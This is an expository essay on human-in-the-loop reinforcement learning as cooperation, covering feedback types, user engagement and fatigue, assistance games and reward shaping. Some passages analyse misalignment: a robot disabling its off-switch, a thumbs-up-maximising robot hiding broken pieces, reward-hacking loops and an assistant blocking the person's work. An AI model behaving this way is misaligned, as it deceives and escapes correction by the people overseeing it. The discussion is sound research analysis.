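# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning as cooperation: how the loop is designed and whether people keep taking part

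## The learning loop and its terms

Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a person's responses shape a program's behaviour as it learns. The program, called an agent, tries something, a person watches and reacts, and the reaction counts towards the score that the agent is trained to raise. The field is also called interactive or collaborative reinforcement learning. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) want discussions of the field to "embrace human interaction and cooperation".

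Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning depends on the cooperation of a person, who can stop taking part. Someone who gave an agent ten corrections on Monday may give it one on Friday, and the reason can't be determined from the log of button presses alone. The agent may have learned enough (satisfaction), or the person may be tired of correcting it (fatigue) or have concluded that corrections change nothing (futility).

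Retzlaff and colleagues argue that all reinforcement learning has people in its loop. Specialists define the problem and design the reward during development, experts guide the agent during learning, domain experts decide during evaluation whether it is ready, and people use it after deployment. That is true, but a question about feedback needs a narrower sense of "human-in-the-loop", in which the agent learns from a person's responses. This happens during the learning phase, and also after deployment if the agent keeps learning.

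### Reinforcement learning in a household

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a robot that arrives in a new home with general training and has to learn, among other things, where its owners want objects stored. Suppose it is in the kitchen holding a clean mug. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the mug in the gripper, the full dishwasher and the cluttered cupboard by the kettle. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as putting the mug in the cupboard, on the open shelf or on the counter. Each action earns a *reward*, a single number for how good that step was. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may always give the same action (mugs go in the cupboard) or give each action a probability (the cupboard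 nine times in ten).

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) formalizes the learning loop in the standard way, as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state after a given action in a given state, a reward function, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent favours immediate rewards over distant ones.

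Discounting matters because a good step now can spoil later ones. The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here t numbers the steps. Suppose the robot can leave the mug on the counter for a reward of 1, but the clutter then ruins the next two placements, which earn 0. Alternatively, it can use one step to clear the cupboard, which earns 0, and then put two things away well for 1 each. With γ = 0.9, the counter returns 1 and the cupboard returns 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so clearing the cupboard is better. With γ = 0.5, the cupboard returns only 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the counter is better. Because homes are unpredictable, the agent has to choose by *expected return*, the average return over everything that might happen. If clearing the cupboard fails half the time and then earns nothing,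 its expected return is only 0.855 even at γ = 0.9, and the robot should use the counter.

All of this assumes a source of rewards. In a board game, the rules can supply them, but no set rules determine where a family keeps its mugs. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) treats tidying as an ongoing process of understanding both the user and the room. The robot has to work out whether an object belongs in the room before it looks for the right surface, and only the person who lives there can judge either decision.

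### One turn of the loop

Suppose a robot puts a mug on an open shelf, and the owner, who likes to keep her mugs out of the dust, presses a thumbs-down button. The system records the press as a number, say −1, for that action. Some designs use the number directly in the reward, while others use it to train a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how this person would judge a placement, including placements she has never seen. Before the press, the model might have predicted 0.2 for a mug on the shelf and 0.1 for a mug in the cupboard. If the press lowers the prediction for the shelf to −0.4, the robot puts the next clean mug in the cupboard. The owner sees this change, which affects whether she presses the button again.

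*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) uses a framework called TAMER, which works much like this. A *trainer*, the person whose feedback the agent learns from, watches the agent and presses keys to give it +1 or −1. The agent takes whichever action it predicts the trainer will rate highest. It ignores future rewards, on the reasoning that a person judging a move has already taken its consequences into account.

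Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out, however, that feedback always arrives some time after the action and may refer to one moment or a whole sequence. If the robot has moved on to the plates by the time the owner presses the button, a crude system will penalize its handling of the plates instead of the earlier action.

Missing feedback is harder to handle. In Li and colleagues' version of TAMER, learning pauses until the next key press. Metz and colleagues mention that missing feedback can instead be read as agreement. The robot would then treat an owner who has given up on pressing the button as satisfied, and would keep filling the shelf.

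### What the person does

The thumbs-down is *evaluative feedback*, a judgement of something the agent did. *Informative advice* suggests what it should do next, as when the owner says "cupboard" while the robot is still holding the mug. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an evaluator only has to recognise a good result, while an adviser typically has to know the right action beforehand, which takes more time and effort. But advice conveys more information. With eight possible places for the mug, naming one carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, compared with one bit for a yes or a no.

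A *preference* is a choice of the better of two or more examples of behaviour. The owner might watch two recordings of the robot clearing the table and pick one. ChatGPT occasionally shows users two answers to the same question so that they can choose between them. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) takes this feature as its starting point. In a *demonstration*, the person does the job while the robot records how. The owner might put the breakfast things away herself, which requires no judgement from her but saves her no work that morning.

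*Implicit feedback* is a signal the system reads from what a person does anyway. Metz and colleagues give the example of an owner who grimaces at a robot's bad cleaning job, or quietly cleans the same spot again after the robot has finished. For chat assistants, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and gaze, reasoning that users rarely give explicit feedback. A user's next message can also serve as feedback, but somebody has to interpret it. One message in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reads "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which the researchers took as both praise and complaint.

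Papers classify feedback differently. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) treats preferences as evaluative feedback, which is reasonable because choosing between two outputs is a way of judging them. Metz and colleagues count spoken remarks as implicit because software has to translate the words before they can serve as a reward. When the question is how much effort feedback takes, it makes more sense to classify it by what the person does. An owner's "cupboard, please" is then explicit, however much processing the words need, because she stops what she is doing to instruct the robot, while a frown is implicit because she doesn't have to stop.

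People can give most of these responses either unprompted or when asked. The household agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) has instructions to ask when a request is ambiguous, such as "that drink" when several drinks are in view. The owner's answer is *system-initiated* feedback, while a thumbs-down she gives unprompted is *user-initiated*.

### Users and annotators

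Much of the feedback used to train language models comes from paid workers. Cai and Li note that the major developers employ teams of full-time annotators to compare answers, then use the comparisons in training. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers hired annotators through a labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. In all, 3,603 people took part; the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest 249. Pay can also depend on the result. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed 7 in-house annotators on hourly pay and 40 external ones who were paid only for accepted conversations and might have to redo a poor one.

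The robot's owner is unpaid, and nobody checks her work. Cai and Li see the same contrast among chat users, who know better than any annotator whether an answer met their need but have no incentive or obligation to judge consistently. Even so, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites earlier research in which users largely wanted to give feedback, particularly when it made them feel in control of the system. Users can also notice when a deployed system begins to falter.

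Keeping people engaged is mainly a problem with users. Annotators also get bored and tired, which may make their labels worse, but their wages give them a reason to continue, and an employer can replace those who leave. They rarely get to find out whether the model improved. The robot's owner gets only a better robot in return for her feedback, and if she stops giving it, no one else can tell the robot where her mugs go.

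Participants in laboratory studies fall somewhere in between. They teach a live agent and can watch it change, but a researcher recruited them and their participation ends with the session. Chang and colleagues' mouse and gaze data have a similar limitation because they come from 59 workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks.

A model can learn from users without closing the loop. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains a model on a fixed collection of real users' conversations and presents continued learning from a deployed model's own conversations as a next step. A user whose complaint ends up in such a collection will see no effect the next day. The complaint may still be useful, but the user can't easily distinguish it from one that nobody read.

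### Participation, product engagement and burden

*Participation* means whether, how often and for how long a person gives feedback. The simplest measure is the number of responses, but it can mislead because an agent that learns quickly finishes its task in fewer steps, which leaves fewer chances to respond. Bignold and colleagues therefore also report the share of steps on which the person gave advice, since ten responses in 20 steps is a much higher rate than ten in 200. They also record how much time people spend. For a system that people keep at home, a study would also need to track whether they give feedback on later days, which a single session can't show.

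Session length alone does not show why a participant stopped. In Bignold and colleagues' experiment, a session ended when the participant either believed the agent had learned the task or tired of giving advice. However, the researchers asked participants afterwards whether they could have spent more time with the agent, had spent too much, or were happy with the time they had spent.

Li and colleagues define engagement as depth of participation, which they measure by the duration of training and the amount and frequency of feedback. This definition is easy to apply but leaves out how the person feels. A trainer who presses keys for an hour out of curiosity scores the same as one who does it out of politeness to the experimenter. The same problem arises in research on health apps. According to *Macro-engagement in mHealth*, theories of engagement largely agree that measuring quantity of use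 is not enough, because engagement is also cognitive and emotional. *Engagement of Users in Digital Health Applications* adds that people may spend longer with an app because it is hard to use.

Counts also miss attention. Cai and Li model a user who compares answers from two language models, A and B, by giving the probability that the user picks A as

½ + η(p − ½),

where p is the share of all people who would prefer A's answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin-tossing to 1 for full care. A fully attentive user picks A 60% of the time if p is 0.6. So does a user with an attentiveness of only 0.2 if everyone would prefer A. The clicks are identical, and nobody can tell the two users apart without some independent estimate of how much better A is.

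*Product engagement* is how much a person uses the system, whether or not they give feedback. *Conceptualising engagement with digital behaviour change interventions* breaks use down into amount, duration, frequency and depth, and distinguishes active users, who post in a forum, from passive ones, who only read. The robot's owner may have it tidy up every evening for a year without rating it once, or she may rate it constantly in the first week because it puts everything in the wrong place.

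*Burden* is the time, effort and annoyance that taking part costs a person. Researchers can time responses, but they generally have to ask people about effort and annoyance. A standard questionnaire for this is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). According to NASA, Sandra Hart of its Ames Research Center developed it in the 1980s. Its six factors are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, the person's own performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, described in the NASA manual, people rate each factor on a scale scored from 0 to 100. For each of the 15 possible pairs of factors, they then choose the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose a factor, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is the sum of the weighted ratings divided by 15.

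Suppose the owner has spent an evening answering the robot's questions. She rates frustration 80, time pressure 60, effort 40, performance 30, mental demand 20 and physical demand 10, which average 40. If her choices give those factors weights of 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 and 0, the score rises to 830 ÷ 15, or about 55, because the three factors she rated highest also have the largest weights.

An earlier version of the questionnaire had nine scales, including fatigue, which its developers dropped because they found it irrelevant to workload. The index therefore measures how demanding a task was, not how tired of it someone has become. The owner could honestly rate giving a thumbs-down as almost no work and still never press the button again.

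## What makes the loop cooperative

Designers mean different things when they call the exchange between trainer and agent cooperation. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) reserve the word for exchanges that go beyond instructing or evaluating an agent, such as a person and an agent solving a problem together and learning from each other. But they acknowledge that all instruction and evaluation could also be modeled as cooperation. An owner who presses thumbs-down to rate her robot's behavior is cooperating with it only in this broader sense.

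### Three senses of cooperation

A *shared goal* means that the person and the agent do well or badly by the same measure. *Mutual adaptation* means that each changes what they do in response to the other. *Division of work* means that each does part of a job so that the other doesn't have to. One of these can occur without another. For example, two chess players adapt to each other but have opposite goals.

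In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues include mutual adaptation in their definition of the field. A robot and a person must interact, the robot must get better at a task as a result, the person must influence the robot's behaviour, and the robot must influence the person's input. A robot that classifies people's moods meets this definition if it trains the classifier on how people react to its actions, but not if it runs a classifier that is already finished.

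The division of work can also depend on expertise. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, points out that a pilot can show an agent how to fly, while a layperson can still give it positive or negative feedback. Researchers can also measure this division. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), a simulated principal and a simulated assistant collected objects, and both earned +1 for each object of the right class and −1 for any other. When moving carried a penalty, the assistant brought in more of the joint reward than the principal.

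When a robot tidies a home and its owner rates the results with a thumbs-up button, the two divide the work. They also adapt to each other if she can see that her feedback changes where the robot puts the next mug. Whether they share a goal depends on how the designer uses her ratings. If the robot's score is the number of thumbs-ups, its goal is approval, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) call an imperfect proxy in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* because it tends to neglect the later effects of a decision. For example, the robot can get a thumbs-up today by cramming the clutter into a cupboard the owner won't open until Sunday.

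A robot that asks a person whether a mug goes in the cupboard or on the shelf can be cooperative in all three senses. The robot carries the mug, and the person supplies information only she has. Its question shapes her answer, which then changes what it does. They share a goal as long as the robot asks in order to put the mug where she wants it.

A loop can learn from a person and still be barely cooperative. Suppose a person scores recordings of robots for what she thinks is an attitude survey, while a company trains a robot on her scores. Her goal is to finish the survey. The robot adapts to her, but she has no reason to adapt to it because she doesn't know a robot is learning from her. She does part of the work of training it without having agreed to. Baraka and colleagues count a person as a teacher "whether intentional or not", so she might qualify as one. But if the recordings are fixed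 in advance, nothing the robot learns can influence her scores.

### A game with one reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) expresses the shared goal mathematically. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an older method, a program watches someone act and infers the reward function behind the behaviour. The paper identifies two faults in this method. First, the program can adopt the person's reward function as its own, so a robot that watches its owner go to the coffee machine every morning might learn to get coffee for itself instead of bringing her some. Second, the method treats the person as an expert acting alone, although someone with a learner beside her might explain, exaggerate or slow down.

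Their alternative, a *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) game, has two players, a human H and a robot R. It consists of:

- a set of states s;
- a set of actions aᴴ for the human and a set of actions aᴿ for the robot;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which now depends on what both players do;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ);
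- a starting distribution P₀ over states and reward parameters, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ.

The game starts by drawing the initial state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose actions, receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and see each other's actions. In the household, θ might be the list of places where the owner wants her things. The list stays the same throughout the game, and the robot starts with only a probability for each possible list.

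Researchers now use the broader name *assistance game* for models in which a person and an agent share one goal that only the person knows at the start. In such a game, a thumbs-down is an action the person takes that gives the agent evidence about that goal. It is not itself the reward. If the agent is a robot putting away mugs, for example, the reward depends on where the mugs end up and where the person wants them.

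Both players receive the same reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, and the designer doesn't have to reward either separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can play optimally while tracking only the current state and its belief about θ.

### Teaching and waiting

In their worked example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot begins by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each.

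Suppose θ = 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. An expert acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ is below 0.5, take the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each yields a total of 51 whatever θ is, while making two staples yields 92(1 − θ), so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

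Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect with simulated players on a grid. In an expert demonstration, the player went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A player giving an instructive demonstration visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that learned from instructive demonstrations did better on every measure.

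The argument for waiting comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which a robot can act at once or leave the decision to the human. Suppose the household robot is about to throw out a chipped mug. It puts a probability of 0.9 on the owner being glad, which is worth 1, and 0.1 on the mug having been her grandmother's, in which case throwing it out is worth −2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the robot holds up the mug and waits, the owner can stop it from throwing out her grandmother's mug. That outcome is then worth 0 instead of −2, and the expected value rises to 0.9.

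That gain depends on the robot being unsure what she wants and on her deciding reasonably well. If she decides wrongly one time in five, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.68, slightly less than throwing the mug away without waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a general version of this result. A robot facing a fully rational human never disables its off-switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants, and even then it may disable it.

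Waiting can make sense even when an agent has nobody to ask. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers an agent that can learn nothing about its true reward function until a later time, when it learns the function itself. Its best policy balances immediate reward against the ability to serve a range of possible goals later. For example, a robot that will be told on Friday which room will be the nursery should stack the boxes in the hall until then, so that the rooms stay clear.

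### Larger games

These examples are small enough to solve by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to turn any CIRL game into a planning problem for one imaginary coordinator, who picks the robot's action together with a rule for what the human does under each possible θ. The number of such choices grows exponentially with the number of possible θ. In the cooking game from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), each player can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing at each step, and the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. Four actions and two recipes give 4² × 4 = 64 choices, and ten recipes would give over four million.

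Malik and colleagues noticed that because the human knows θ, the planner can directly compute her best reply to any robot plan. The planner then searches over only the robot's four actions. In the solutions to larger games, the human sometimes took an action that was worse for the task but showed more clearly what she wanted, and the robot interpreted it as a signal.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) increased the number of possible goals from fewer than 20 to more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in *AssistanceZero*. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The person and the assistant both receive +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each wrong one. An ordinary reinforcement-learning method learned to do almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses lost points. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict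 the plan and the builder's next actions, then uses those predictions to look ahead when choosing its actions.

With a simulated builder, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with it than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The participants' ordinary building also served as feedback. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often broke the others.

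How a robot interprets such actions can decide whether anyone can correct it. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, one target shape needs its next block at the side, while the other can take it at the side or on top. The human wants the first and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is simply building reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have done this half the time. If it began with belief b in the first shape, its new belief is

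b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

Starting from b = 0.25, this raises b to only 0.4, and the robot confidently completes the wrong shape. Placing the block on top would do no better, so no move gets her the shape she wants. A robot that expects her to teach it infers more from her move. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side means she wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that for a certain class of games this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step and yields optimal play.

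The human and the robot still have to interpret a signal the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed the pair's best policies as if someone could program the human as well as the robot, which they said was infeasible in reality. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for repeated games in which the human's wishes can change from round to round. It gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee: over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most theorists doubt.

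Their construction depends on the human and the assistant adapting to each other at different rates. The human rarely changes strategy, while the assistant keeps adjusting to her. If both revised their signals every round, neither would have anything stable to learn. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, whereas a household robot often has to get that information from its owner.

### When a question is worth its cost

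Asking a question takes the user's time, and in an assistance game that lowers the robot's reward too. Suppose a robot believes with probability p, at least one half, that a user prefers option A to option B. The choice will come up n times, a right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and answering a question lowers the user's payoff by c. The user answers truthfully and doesn't change her mind.

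If the agent never asks, it picks A every time and expects to earn np. If it asks once, it is right every time and earns n − c. Asking pays when n − c > np, that is, when

n(1 − p) > c.

With n = 10 and c = 0.5, a question at p = 0.6 prevents four expected mistakes and is well worth asking. At p = 0.97, it prevents 0.3 of an expected mistake, which is less than c, so it isn't worth asking. The agent should stop asking once p passes 0.95. If a choice comes up only once, the agent shouldn't ask even at p = 0.6.

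A good partner needs less feedback as it learns. A robot new to a house with 40 kinds of object might ask about most of them in its first week, but only about a new sieve in its second month. Its owner would then give almost no answers even if she was as willing to help as ever, so a drop in feedback does not by itself show that people have disengaged.

Asking is worthwhile less often if the owner can correct the robot afterwards. Suppose the robot acts first and the owner corrects it if it is wrong, and that a correction, like a question, subtracts c from the total. With probability 1 − p, the robot is wrong and the total falls by one good placement plus c, so the expected total is n − (1 − p)(1 + c). At c = 0.5, acting first beats asking once p exceeds two thirds. For p between 0.67 and 0.95, asking looked worthwhile when the owner couldn't correct the robot, but acting first is better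 when she can.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar comparison into language-model assistants. Its method, REVOIR, predicts the likely answers to a question, estimates how much each would improve its actions, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering task, REVOIR asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its wrong answers, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell.

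All of these users were programs, and the designers chose the penalties. In the cooking tasks, they set the penalty for a question at 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. An owner interrupted during dinner may weigh a question much more heavily, and acting first works only if she still bothers to correct the robot.

### Satisfaction, fatigue and futility

The owner faces a similar calculation when she sees a mug in the wrong place. Suppose the mistake will recur n times unless she corrects it, she loses 1 each time, and she thinks a correction will work with probability q. If she weighs only these things, she presses the button when nq > c. For example, if n = 2, q = 0.5 and c = 0.5, she expects the correction to save her 1, so she makes it.

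Each of the three explanations of falling feedback changes a different term:

- *Satisfaction*: there are few mistakes left that she minds, so n is close to zero.
- *Fatigue*: the mistake still bothers her and she still expects a correction to work, but tiredness has raised c, say to 1.2.
- *Futility*: her estimate of q has dropped, say to 0.2, so that a correction is worth only 0.4 to her.

Lindner and El-Assady object that most models of human feedback are static, although a user's energy and motivation may change during an interaction. In a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, the reward parameter θ is fixed, so a designer who wants to model the human's fatigue has to include it in the state.

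To tell the three apart, an observer first needs to know how many mistakes the robot made. If the owner corrected ten of its twelve mistakes on Monday and its only mistake on Friday, she is as engaged as before. If it made twelve mistakes on Friday too and she corrected only one, satisfaction is a poor explanation for the drop. Someone has to count the mistakes independently of her feedback but by her standards, because a mug she doesn't mind having on the shelf isn't a mistake.

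Finding out whether an owner is tired or thinks corrections are futile requires changing the conditions. Rest should help a tired owner, but one who has given up needs to see a correction work.

| If the main cause is | Share of mistakes she corrects | After a few days' rest | After a new kind of mistake | After she sees a correction work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Stays high | Little change | Feedback returns | Little change |
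| Fatigue | Falls | Recovers | Stays low while she is tired | Little change |
| Futility | Falls | Stays low | Stays low | Recovers |

In practice, it will be harder to tell whether an owner has stopped giving feedback because she is tired or because it seems pointless. Correcting a robot that ignores her is also tiring, and one visible success might cheer her up even if she is tired. When the robot asks for feedback, a drop in answers may only mean that it is asking less, so the share of its questions that she answers is a better measure. It also matters whether she still uses the robot, since she will give no feedback if she has stopped.

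### Objections

One objection is that a reward button is one-way. The owner can't use it to explain that shelves are fine for glasses, and the robot can't use it to ask what she meant. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* adds that a single number carries little information, whereas people who explain a goal to each other communicate throughout and respond to what they see. The defence is that the robot answers through its behaviour. When it puts the next mug in the cupboard, the owner learns that her press counted. This works if the robot changes its behaviour in front of her within a day or so, but a user whose ratings go into a model released months later gets no such answer, so that loop can hardly be called mutual adaptation.

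Another objection is that real people are less rational than the model assumes. In a study by Laidlaw and colleagues, human participants had finished 42% of a house after five minutes, while simulated builders trained purely to maximise reward had finished 96 or 97%. Those builders were also poor predictors of what people did next. But a simulated builder that combined imitation of recorded players with planning reached 44%, and the assistant that helped real participants had trained with it. Malik and colleagues had already replaced the perfectly rational player with one who tends to choose better actions. So the framework doesn't require perfect rationality, but it does require a decent model of the person. In the simulations of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), where the person is still finding out what she likes, an assistant that assumed she already knew could leave her worse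 off than if she had no assistant.

Calling the loop cooperative can also hide unpaid work. Taylor's case for human help assumes that people are "willing and able" to give it, which leaves open what they get in return. In the cost-of-asking example, suppose p is 0.6 and the choice will come up only once more for this user, but once each for 1,000 customers who share her taste. Her answer saves those customers 400 expected mistakes in total, so the company should want to ask. But it saves her only 0.4 of a mistake, and the effort of answering is as bad for her as 0.5 of a mistake. She may be happy to help anyway, or the company may pay her, as it would an annotator. Otherwise, she is doing work for the company that leaves her worse off. An assistance game rules this out in theory, because R is the user's own reward and includes the effort of answering. A company that optimises its own revenue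 is not playing an assistance game, even if it describes its system as one.

The most serious worry is that an agent that gains from feedback may manipulate the person who gives it. If the reward is a thumbs-up, a robot that breaks a mug and hides the pieces scores better than one that leaves them in view. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the same problem in language models trained on annotators' ratings, since annotators can rate an unhelpful answer highly because it looks good. They argue that assistance games remove this incentive because the reward depends on what the person wants, and hiding the pieces doesn't mend the mug. The same danger arises for an agent that gets more attention when it misbehaves and for a chat assistant trained on its users' approval.

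Defenders of that argument rely on the fact that a CIRL game contains a true reward function by construction. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* replies that the difficulty remains, because the agent still needs assumptions to infer people's preferences from their behavior. If a robot takes a weary "fine, leave it there" for a sincere preference, it will learn the wrong θ and act on it. Small changes to the reward can also bring the bad incentive back. When their first method failed, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warned that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

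## How human feedback enters the reward

When an owner presses thumbs-down, her robot's software can use the resulting −1 in several ways. It can add the number to a reward the robot already receives, train a model to predict her presses and then choose the action the model scores highest, or change the policy directly. Alternatively, she can compare pairs of recordings instead of pressing a button, and the software can fit a reward model to her choices. These designs rest on different assumptions about what a person means by her feedback, and the same press can improve the robot's behaviour under one design and worsen it under another.

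### Adding feedback to an existing reward

Suppose the manufacturer has programmed a reward of 2 for a mug that reaches the cupboard and nothing for the steps before. A robot learns slowly from such a rare reward, so the designer adds the owner's feedback to it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi give the general formula:

R′ = R + F

In *reward shaping*, an extra reward, F, is added to the reward from the environment, R. The agent learns from the total as it would from any other reward.

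The formula treats a thumbs-up as reward that the robot should maximise. That causes trouble if the owner only means "good start". Suppose she gives 1 each time the robot picks up a mug. With γ = 0.9, picking up the mug and putting it away earns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Picking it up, putting it back on the table and repeating this forever earns 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, so the best policy for the new reward is never to put the mug away. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi mention a boat-racing agent with a similar fault, which learned to hit special targets along the track instead of heading for the finish.

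Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of F that can't cause this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, for how promising it is. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let Φ be 1 while the robot holds a mug and 0 otherwise. Picking up the mug earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Putting it back on the table earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, or −0.9 after discounting, so the round trip earns nothing. Putting the mug in the cupboard instead earns the delivery reward of 2 plus the same shaping reward of −1. The whole delivery therefore earns 0.9 + 0.9 × (2 − 1) = 1.8, the same as without shaping.

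The same cancellation happens in general. If the robot passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This holds for an endless task if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore shifts the return from s₀ by the same amount whatever the robot does, so the best policy doesn't change. But the robot may find that policy sooner, because it gets a useful signal when it picks up the mug. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that no other kind of added reward preserves the best policy in every environment.

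Ordinary feedback rarely has this safe form, because people press to rate an action, whereas a potential is a score for a situation. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tried to convert feedback on actions into a potential. They worked with Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. Starting with a model, Ĥ(s, a), already trained on a person's feedback to predict the feedback for taking action a in state s, they tested eight ways of using it to help an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

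One of them was plain reward shaping with a weight w that fades:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + w × Ĥ(s, a)

Knox and Stone multiplied w by 0.98 after every episode (one attempt at the hill). The person's influence falls to 13% of its initial strength after 100 episodes and almost to zero after 500, so a flaw in the feedback can't mislead the agent forever. This worked better than learning from the environment alone. The best method overall left the reward unchanged and added Ĥ only when choosing an action, an idea that DQN-TAMER later applied to neural networks. The potential-based version, which used the highest predicted feedback in each state as its potential, had the least effect of the eight methods. Knox and Stone suggest that a trainer's feedback mostly shows which action is better in a given state, and shows very little about which states are better. If so, potential-based shaping protects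 the best policy but discards most of what the person contributed. However, the test covered only one task and models from two trainers.

### A loop worth 50

Some systems have no reward from the environment and use human feedback alone. Suppose a delivery ends when the mug is in the cupboard, and the owner gives 10 for that. On the way, she gives 1 when the robot moves towards the cupboard and, being kind, nothing when it wanders back. A robot that walks to and fro then collects 0.5 per step on average. With γ = 0.99, this is worth

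0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 50.

Delivering the mug earns a reward of 10 but stops any further reward, so a robot that maximises its return will walk up to the cupboard and turn round.

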